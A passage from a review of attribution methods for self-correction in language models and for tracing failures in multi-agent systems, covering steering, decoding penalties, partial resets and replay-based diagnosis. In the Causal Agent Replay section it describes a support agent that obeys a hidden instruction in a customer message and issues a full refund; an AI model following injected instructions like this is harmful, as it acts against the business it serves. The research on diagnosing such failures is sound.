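to the input tokens with integrated gradients. This is a contrastive attribution of whole answers. In text models, they select the three tokens that most favour each answer. They mask each group in turn and record how the model's internal state changes at every layer. For each group, principal component analysis then finds the main direction of these changes across the 50 questions. Subtracting one direction from the other gives a steering vector v for each layer.

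When the model answers new questions, a program replaces each internal state h with

(h + λv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + λv‖

where λ sets the strength of the steering. The second factor restores the state's original size, which is meant to limit side effects. A principal component defines a line but not which way to move along it, so the program also has to determine which end of the line favours the preferred answers.

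On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GrAInS raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 34.2% to 47.4%. CAA, a steering method that doesn't attribute tokens, reached 44.6%, so most of the gain was possible without token attribution. The two methods differed more in their side effects. GrAInS lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 69.3% to 69.2%, while CAA lowered it to 51.5%.

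GrAInS prevents some wrong answers, but it does not diagnose them as they occur. It computes the attributions once, from pairs of answers that someone has already judged, and applies the same vectors to every new question. Nguyen and colleagues note that there is no formal guarantee that changing internal states in this way will correct a model's behaviour.

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, apply attribution to each token as the model writes, but they attribute it to layers instead of input words. They switch off a block of neighbouring MLP layers and measure the effect on a candidate token v:

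δ(v) = log P(v) − log P(v with the block switched off)

The block of layers selected in each model is the one that contributes most to correct factual answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it runs from layer 12 to layer 18. Names, numbers and other factual tokens generally have a high δ, but false ones have unusually high values more often than true ones.

Their method, DESCAPE, penalises these unusually high values. Computing δ takes a second run of the model, so they train a small network, called a probe, to estimate it. They then choose tokens by the score

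log P(v) − 0.5 · max(0, δ̂(v) − 3) + 0.3 · [0.5 ≤ δ̂(v) < 3]

where δ̂ is the estimate and the last bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives "Finland" a probability of 0.5 and "Estonia" 0.3, with estimates of 5 and 2. Finland scores −0.69 − 1, or −1.69, and Estonia scores −1.20 + 0.3, or −0.90, so the program prefers Estonia.

The results vary by model and test. A measure of factual accuracy in generated biographies rose from 47.1 to 67.2 for Llama-3.1, but only from 47.0 to 47.9 for Mistral and from 40.7 to 40.8 for Qwen2.5. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 44.4% to 48.5% for Llama-3.1, although truthfulness alone fell slightly, from 62.9% to 62.0%. On one set of short factual questions, the share of Llama's answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. Ryu and colleagues attribute part of this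 fall to longer answers, since a measure that counts partial matches fell only from 25.2% to 23.4%.

The probe also led to better answers than the more accurate attribution it was trained to imitate. Llama's combined score on TruthfulQA was 46.7% with the actual values of δ and 48.5% with the probe. Mistral's truthfulness fell from 66.3% to 60.2% with the actual values but rose to 67.6% with the probe. The probe may have learned something useful beyond the attribution, or the gains may depend on details of the scoring rule.

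DESCAPE comes closer to self-correction than GrAInS because it can penalize a doubtful token without needing the right answer. But a high δ only suggests an error, so the penalty can also suppress correct tokens. The method also does not distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it learned but fails to produce. If the model never learned the fact, choosing another token may only replace one false statement with another.

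### Erasing part of the reasoning

A more direct repair is to erase the tokens that led to an answer and have the model fill them in again. Diffusion language models are convenient for testing this because they start from a row of blank positions and can fill them in any order. Once written, a token normally stays and influences whatever the model writes next.

In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) tested how far this earlier text keeps a model from using new evidence. They used multiple-choice questions that require facts from more than one article. Each prompt contained a wrong answer, presented as a user's belief that the model should check. The model had 32 steps to fill 64 positions for its reasoning and one for the answer. At step 20, a program added evidence in a reserved space. At step 24, it erased either the answer alone or the answer and all the reasoning, and the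 model filled the blanks again.

They tried this with three models on 150 questions, using correct evidence, false evidence, or a message that no evidence was available.

| Erased at step 24 | Accuracy, correct evidence | Accuracy, no evidence | Chose the false answer, false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Answer | 55.6% | 42.0% | 51.1% |
| Answer and reasoning | 96.7% | 33.6% | 90.0% |

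When only the answer was erased, the models often rebuilt it from the old reasoning. Erasing the reasoning as well let them use the evidence. A second attempt without evidence lowered accuracy. The models also followed false evidence almost as readily as correct evidence, so a system using this repair would need a way to distinguish the two.

To confirm that the reasoning was responsible, Liao and Li copied reasoning from one run into another. Among runs with correct evidence from an early step, accuracy was 70.4% when the models kept their own reasoning and 54.0% when they received reasoning from a run that had been given false evidence. When the copied tokens were shuffled, accuracy was 86.2%. The misleading reasoning did more harm when it was coherent than when it was shuffled, although shuffling also made the text unnatural.

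They then tested whether attribution could find a smaller set of tokens to erase. For each reasoning token j, they blanked out the answer and measured how much also blanking out j changed the probability of the old answer d:

aⱼ = | log P(d with the answer blank) − log P(d with the answer and j blank) |

The attribution method is leave-one-out. A program erased the answer and the highest-ranked reasoning tokens, and the model filled them in again. Each comparison with random tokens used five random sets of the same size. The results below combine two models, Dream and LLaDA, on 50 questions that the researchers had also used while developing the experiment.

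| Reasoning tokens erased | Ranked by attribution: accuracy, correct evidence | Random tokens: accuracy, correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% |
| A quarter (16) | 49% | 45.6% |
| Half (32) | 66% | 49.2% |
| Enough to cover 80% of the attribution (30.7 on average) | 65% | 46.8% |
| Three quarters (48) | 70% | 59.4% |
| All (64) | 99% | 99% |

Erasing the half of the tokens with the highest attribution scores beat erasing tokens at random by 16.8 points (95% interval 9.0 to 25.2). It also beat erasing the most recently written half, which gave 55%, and erasing the half in which the model had least confidence, which gave 54%. The attribution therefore identified tokens that helped keep the old answer in place.

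The repair was still far from complete. Erasing the whole reasoning raised accuracy by 53 points over erasing the answer alone, but erasing the tokens that carried 80% of the attribution recovered only 19 of those points. Even when only the 16 lowest-ranked tokens were left in place, accuracy was 29 points lower than after a full reset.

One likely reason is repetition. If the old answer appears three times in the reasoning, removing any one occurrence changes little, so all three get low scores. Liao and Li leave joint effects between tokens to future work.

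Another ranking measured how blanking out the answer changed the probability of each reasoning token. Although the top quarter of the tokens held 97.3% of this attribution, erasing the top half gave 53% accuracy, compared with 54% for a matched random half. A repair depends on the opposite direction, how the reasoning affects the answer. Rankings in the two directions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.115.

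The partial reset did not save computation over the full one either. Ranking the tokens took up to 65 evaluations of the model, about twice the 32 steps used to write the original answer. A partial reset would make more sense for long reasoning that is mostly sound. When correct evidence had arrived early in an arithmetic task, Dream's accuracy was 64% if only the answer was erased but 38% if the reasoning was erased too, because the full reset also removed useful work.

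Whether a full reset is needed depends on the model and the kind of answer. On 100 questions that required a short written answer, the full reset raised LLaDA's accuracy from 8% to 54% and iLLaDA's from 4% to 67%, but Dream's only from 65% to 66%. Putting the evidence in the prompt and starting again gave similar results, with 57% for LLaDA, 70% for iLLaDA and 64% for Dream.

### Detecting, locating and correcting

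These experiments tested different parts of self-correction. The table lists what each method changed and where it got its information about what was wrong or undesirable.

| Method | How it detects a problem | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| AMPLIFY and Self-AMPLIFY | Right answers to example questions | Answers to later questions |
| SR-NLE | It does not check the answer | The explanation |
| iFlip | The classifier's label | The edited text |
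| GrAInS | Pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers | Answers to later questions |
| DESCAPE | An unusually high layer attribution | The answer while the model writes it |
| Partial reset | New evidence from outside | The present answer |

DESCAPE is the only one of these methods that detects possible errors in new answers from the model's own internal signals, and its results are uneven. The partial reset corrects current answers, but the evidence has to come from outside the model.

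Earlier research found the same dependence on outside information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the models they tested often did worse after reviewing their reasoning without external feedback. Those models are now old, and current ones reason much better, so the result is not a fixed limit on what language models can do.

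An attribution is supposed to help with locating an error, the step between detecting and correcting it. In the 2026 study that measured detection and correction separately, Li also told the models where their errors were, which made all three worse at correcting them. Even reliable information about an error's location is evidently not always enough. Liao and Li's results, which come from a different kind of model, suggest this may be because the rest of a wrong solution can lead the model back to the same answer if it remains visible.

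## Agents that trace a failure to one step or component

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, calling tools such as search engines or payment systems and acting on the results. When it fails, the cause may be one of those steps, a tool, the agent's written instructions or, in a team of agents, one member's work. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so changing one step can change everything after it.

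*TRACE* (2026) describes a planted fault whose effects spread in this way. An instruction file allows standard payment of invoices under $50,000, although company policy sets the limit at $25,000. An agent asked to pay a $45,000 invoice is therefore expected to bypass the procurement department. Two later steps are then expected to ignore records showing that the invoice needs review and that approval is pending. Because the mistake is in the file, the step that bypasses procurement follows its instructions correctly.

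### Reading the log

The simplest approach is to give a language model the log of a failed run and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the right step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. A method can name the right agent but the wrong step, because an agent may act many times in a run.

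Scores have improved since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model turn the log into a graph whose links show where a later step reused faulty work from an earlier one. The model then follows the links backwards, checking each against the log. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model together with the software that runs it. The table compares both methods with a plain reading of the log and with CHIEF, an earlier method that arranges the log in a fixed hierarchy.

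| Method | Model | Automatically generated teams: agent / step | Hand-crafted teams: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Opus 5 | 67.2% / 46.4% | 50.0% / 22.4% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8% / 45.6% | 72.4% / 29.3% |
| Influence graph | Opus 5 | 71.2% / 55.2% | 63.8% / 29.3% |
| CoEvo-RSI | Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2% / 44.7% | 68.4% / 29.3% |

The hand-crafted part contains only 58 logs, so 29.3% means 17 correct steps, and no method in either paper's comparison does better. How the log is presented also affects accuracy, especially for weaker models. In tests by Bakish and colleagues, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent was alone enough to raise step accuracy on the automatically generated teams from 20.6% to 48.4% for Sonnet 4, but only from 46.4% to 48.8% for Opus 5.

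The benchmark's 2026 successor, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failures involving text, images and video. The failures come from replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injecting an error there and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only the errors that turned success into failure. Of the systems that Su and colleagues compared, their own named the right agent most often (69.4% of cases) and Qwen3.8-Max named the right step most often (72.4%). Qwen3.8-Max named the right agent in only 65.0% of cases, so it must sometimes have named the right step but the wrong agent, even though the right step determines the agent.

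These scores are hard to interpret because planting an error can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately, so it could not check one step against another. It still found the faulty step in 100% of runs from one system and 95.2% from the other. On the first system, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in only 56% to 59% of runs.

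In 310 of that system's 311 runs, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the planted error. Small models fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not fine-tuned on the labels, dropped by at most 9 points.

A system investigating its own failures would mostly face natural errors rather than planted ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both, a similar classifier located 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. A faulty step can also be guessed from its position, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports accuracy as a gain over guessing from position alone.

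### Resampling a step

A program can also test a step by changing it and running the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the earlier decision, so it would be a mistake to blame that step.

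Causal Agent Replay (CAR) tests each step as follows:

1. Restore the exact state the agent was in before the step, including its instructions and message history.
2. Let the same model choose its action again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and score the outcome.
4. Repeat this several times and estimate how often the run still fails.

For a run that failed, the effect of step k is

effect = 1 − P(failure | step k resampled)

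An early step can have a large effect even if it was harmless, because resampling it also gives every later step another chance. CAR therefore selects the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, given the uncertainty of the estimate. Shah calls this the point of commitment, since resampling later steps no longer rescues the run.

Resampling would probably miss the wrong payment limit in the instruction file, because the agent would read the same file and make the same mistake. CAR has four other interventions, which force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history or switch to another model. Correcting the limit in the agent's history could reveal the file's role, but someone would first have to suspect the file.

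### When either step could have rescued the run

Suppose a simplified payment agent makes two decisions. It first misjudges which approval rule applies, then overlooks a warning that the invoice needs a review. The payment goes wrong only if the agent makes both mistakes, so correcting either one prevents the error. Suppose also that each decision, when resampled, is wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other.

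| Decisions kept as they happened | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Approval rule only | 0.30 |
| Overlooked warning only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Resampling the first decision also resamples the second, so the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, which is more than the total drop of 0.91 from resampling both decisions.

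CAR's second estimator applies Shapley's rule, treating the steps as players. Keeping the first decision raises the probability of failure by 0.21 if the second is still being resampled, and by 0.70 if the second is also kept. The first decision's score is the average of the two, 0.455, and the second decision gets the same score. Shah tested the estimator on an artificial run with this structure and a third, irrelevant step. It returned 0.44 and 0.45 for the two decisions and about 0 for the irrelevant step.

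No single step is responsible for the failure in this example. Who&When's definition would select the first decision because it is the earliest error, while CAR's point of commitment is the second. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark a reasonable diagnosis wrong, which is why *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects several experts' attributions and reasons for each failure. The equal Shapley values don't determine which decision to repair either. Teaching the agent to heed warnings might be the better choice because doing so could also help it catch other mistakes.

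If a run contains two mistakes and either is enough to cause the failure, correcting only one will not prevent it. Experiments suggest that combinations of faults matter. In *VERSE* (2026), a single planted fault made 35.7% of runs fail, and two at once made 81.0% fail. BLAME, a benchmark introduced in *POIROT* (2026), includes such combinations and counts a diagnosis as correct only if it identifies all the faulty parts of the system and no others.

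### Replacing a step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a proposed correction instead of resampling it. A language model proposes three small corrections based on the step, its context and feedback about the failure. For each correction, CausalFlow keeps the earlier steps, recomputes the later ones that depend on the change, and checks whether the run now succeeds. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if any correction works and 0 otherwise. CausalFlow then selects the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

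In the two-decision example, both decisions could score 1. A score of 1 means that the run can be repaired at that step, not necessarily that the error arose there. If the model that proposes corrections can work out the right answer, it might repair the run at a late step that only repeated an earlier mistake.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The table compares it with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its whole answer.

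| Task | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | How CausalFlow checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 52.4% | 2.9% | Predicted the outcome |
| Programming | 41.2% | 80.3% | Ran the code |
| Difficult web questions | 21.9% | 16.7% | Predicted the outcome |
| Medical web research | 44.5% | 3.8% | Predicted the outcome |

CausalFlow reran the repaired work only on the programming task, where Self-Refine repaired almost twice as large a share of failures as CausalFlow did. CausalFlow made smaller edits, which may preserve more of what was already right. The programming figures also contain an error, since the paper lists 523 successes and 488 failures, a total of 1,011, for only 947 problems.

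On the mathematics problems, CausalFlow's repairs raised accuracy from 75.0% to 88.1%, but this only recovered what the method had lost by requiring the agent to record its work in separate, labelled steps. The model also scored 88.1% when it answered each question once without that structure.

### Repairs that work for a different model

A repair changes one step, but an agent still has to complete the rest of the task. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, therefore measure the value of a repair for a particular agent:

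net gain = P(success | new action) − P(success | original action)

The second term is necessary because the agent might succeed on a second attempt even without the repair. CausalFlow does not subtract it.

They collected failed runs of small agents and a set of possible repairs for each. To choose a repair, they tested the candidates either with the agent that would carry it out or with a substitute, and compared the results. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent was Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing repairs with its own reruns raised the success probability by 0.71 compared with choosing at random. Using reruns of the larger Qwen2.5-14B instead reduced that gain by 0.25. Testing each candidate with twenty reruns of the larger model worked no better than testing it with two of the agent's own.

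A stronger model may succeed whichever repair it receives, so its results are a poor guide to which repair a weaker agent needs. In one failed household task, the best repair for the 7B agent was going to the fridge at the first step. The 14B model already succeeded from the first step without help, so its best repair was the same action at step 20.

Retraining the agent created an even larger mismatch. After one round of training on verified repairs, the loss was 0.55 to 0.60 when the new version chose repairs for the old one. The loss was only 0.02 to 0.05 when the old version chose for the new one, but choosing well also benefited the new version much less (0.10 to 0.17). A system that stores repairs for later use should therefore record which agent version each one was tested on, as Liao and Liang recommend.

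The rule for accepting a repair also matters. In the household tasks and a simple grid world, Liao and Liang tried rules based on earlier methods, including one that, like CausalFlow, accepts a repair as soon as a single replay succeeds. Even with the agent's own reruns, these rules lost 0.23 to 0.58 because they do not rank the repairs they accept. Rerunning each candidate three times and choosing the best lost only 0.07 in the household tasks and 0.11 in the grid world.

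Using a substitute model lost only 0.03 on τ²-bench, a test of customer service with simulated customers. Choosing well gained only 0.10 there, so there was little room for a larger loss.

### From diagnosis to repair in customer service

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles complaints for a food-delivery platform in seven regions. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model, CARE-31B. It first trained this model on past conversations, then used the model's failures to improve it over five rounds.

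A separate, more capable language model inspects conversations around the clock. An independent reviewer has to confirm each failure before the system attributes it to one of five causes, each with its own repair:

| Cause | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model's decision | The error recurs with the same context and working tools | Train the model on a corrected decision |
| Instructions or prompt | They are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Revise them |
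| Tools or surrounding software | Formats or routes do not match | Repair the software |
| The inspection | The verdict lacks support or the reviewers disagree | Recalibrate the inspection and discard the label |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, missing file or failed write | Restore the service and assign no quality label |

Where possible, the system replays the case, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls a similar procedure differential testing. If the replays do not isolate a single cause, the system labels the case as having several causes or an unknown one, and holds it back from training. This should prevent the model from learning to work around a broken tool.

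One case from the deployment shows why such a label is useful. A customer had paid for an order from one restaurant, but the agent reported on an older order from another. The customer corrected the agent, but the next order card still showed the older order. The reviewer confirmed the failure and traced it to the agent's first report on the wrong order. However, the tool for finding the current order had returned the older one, so both the model and the tool may have contributed.

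If a tool was at fault first, the system sends the case to software repair, even if the model made mistakes later. When it attributes the failure to the model, it cuts the conversation off at the first wrong decision, and another language model writes the smallest correction supported by the information available at that point. For example, if a tool had reported only that an order was "not picked up", the correction may delete a claim that the food was still being prepared, but may not add a status that became known later.

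An independent check then accepts or rejects the correction. During training, a frozen copy of CARE-31B receives the diagnosis and the correction, and the model learns to match that copy's word probabilities without receiving either.

Each new version faced the same 559 simulated cases and also served real customers alongside GPT-5.4.

| Model | Failures confirmed by inspection | Simulated cases passed | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
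|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-31B before the five rounds | 6.42% | 93.0% | −4.6 points |
| After round 3 | 4.47% | 95.3% | −3.1 points |
| After round 4 | 4.11% | 95.2% | +0.3 points |
| After round 5 | 1.97% | 94.1% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | 96.8% | – |

The final version made fewer confirmed mistakes than GPT-5.4 in the inspection, which counts serious faults in how the agent handled a conversation. But it completed fewer cases correctly in the simulation, which checks whether the agent took the required steps and reached the right result. Its lead in customer satisfaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%.

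The final failure rate is based on 11 cases. It may be slightly too low, because Jiang and colleagues trained four variants in the last round and deployed the one that scored best on these same cases. Two of the four had a lower combined score than the previous version, so they would not have qualified for release. A model trained on the same corrections by another method, which teaches it to prefer the corrected reply over the wrong one, did far worse. It handed customers to human staff in the first turn and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

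These results do not show how much the attribution contributed. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the attribution was right, and they did not train a comparison model on failures that had not gone through this step. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions. The system corrects itself only in a limited sense, because outside models find and diagnose the failures and a person approves each release.

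### Limits of replay

Replaying steps can take a lot of computation. Testing each step of a 30-step run with 20 reruns takes 600 partial runs. Estimating Shapley values from ten random orders would take about 6,000 partial runs, because CAR makes fresh runs for every order to avoid understating the uncertainty. Reading logs takes much less computation. Su and colleagues estimate that their small model can process the whole Who&When benchmark for $0.16.

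A system could run fewer replays by reading the log first and replaying only the doubtful cases. In *VERSE*, 45% of diagnoses had a stated confidence above 0.85, and 95% of those were right. Another option is to use replay once, to create training data. *AgenTracer* describes a model with 8 billion weights, trained this way, that outperformed much larger models of its time. In the comparison by Bakish and colleagues, it found the right step for 37.3% of the automatically generated teams, a lower share than Opus 5 achieved by reading only the raw log.

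Every replay also needs a reliable verdict on whether the new run succeeded. *Verifying the Verifiers* points out that some apparent agent failures are defects in the test, and that training on them can make an agent worse. The paper's automated judge, which could run code and inspect error logs, had an agreement of 0.83 with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between people was 0.93. Without such a check, a replay program might search for a faulty step in a run that contained no mistake.

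Some actions cannot safely be repeated. Replaying a refund with the real payment system could send the money twice, so Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real side effects out of scope. Liao and Liang use only environments that they can restore exactly. Jiang and colleagues test new versions in a simulated business but have not yet measured how closely it resembles the real one. Conversations are also hard to replay, because once the agent replies differently, the customer's recorded answer may no longer fit, and the rest of the replay depends on guessing what the customer would have said.
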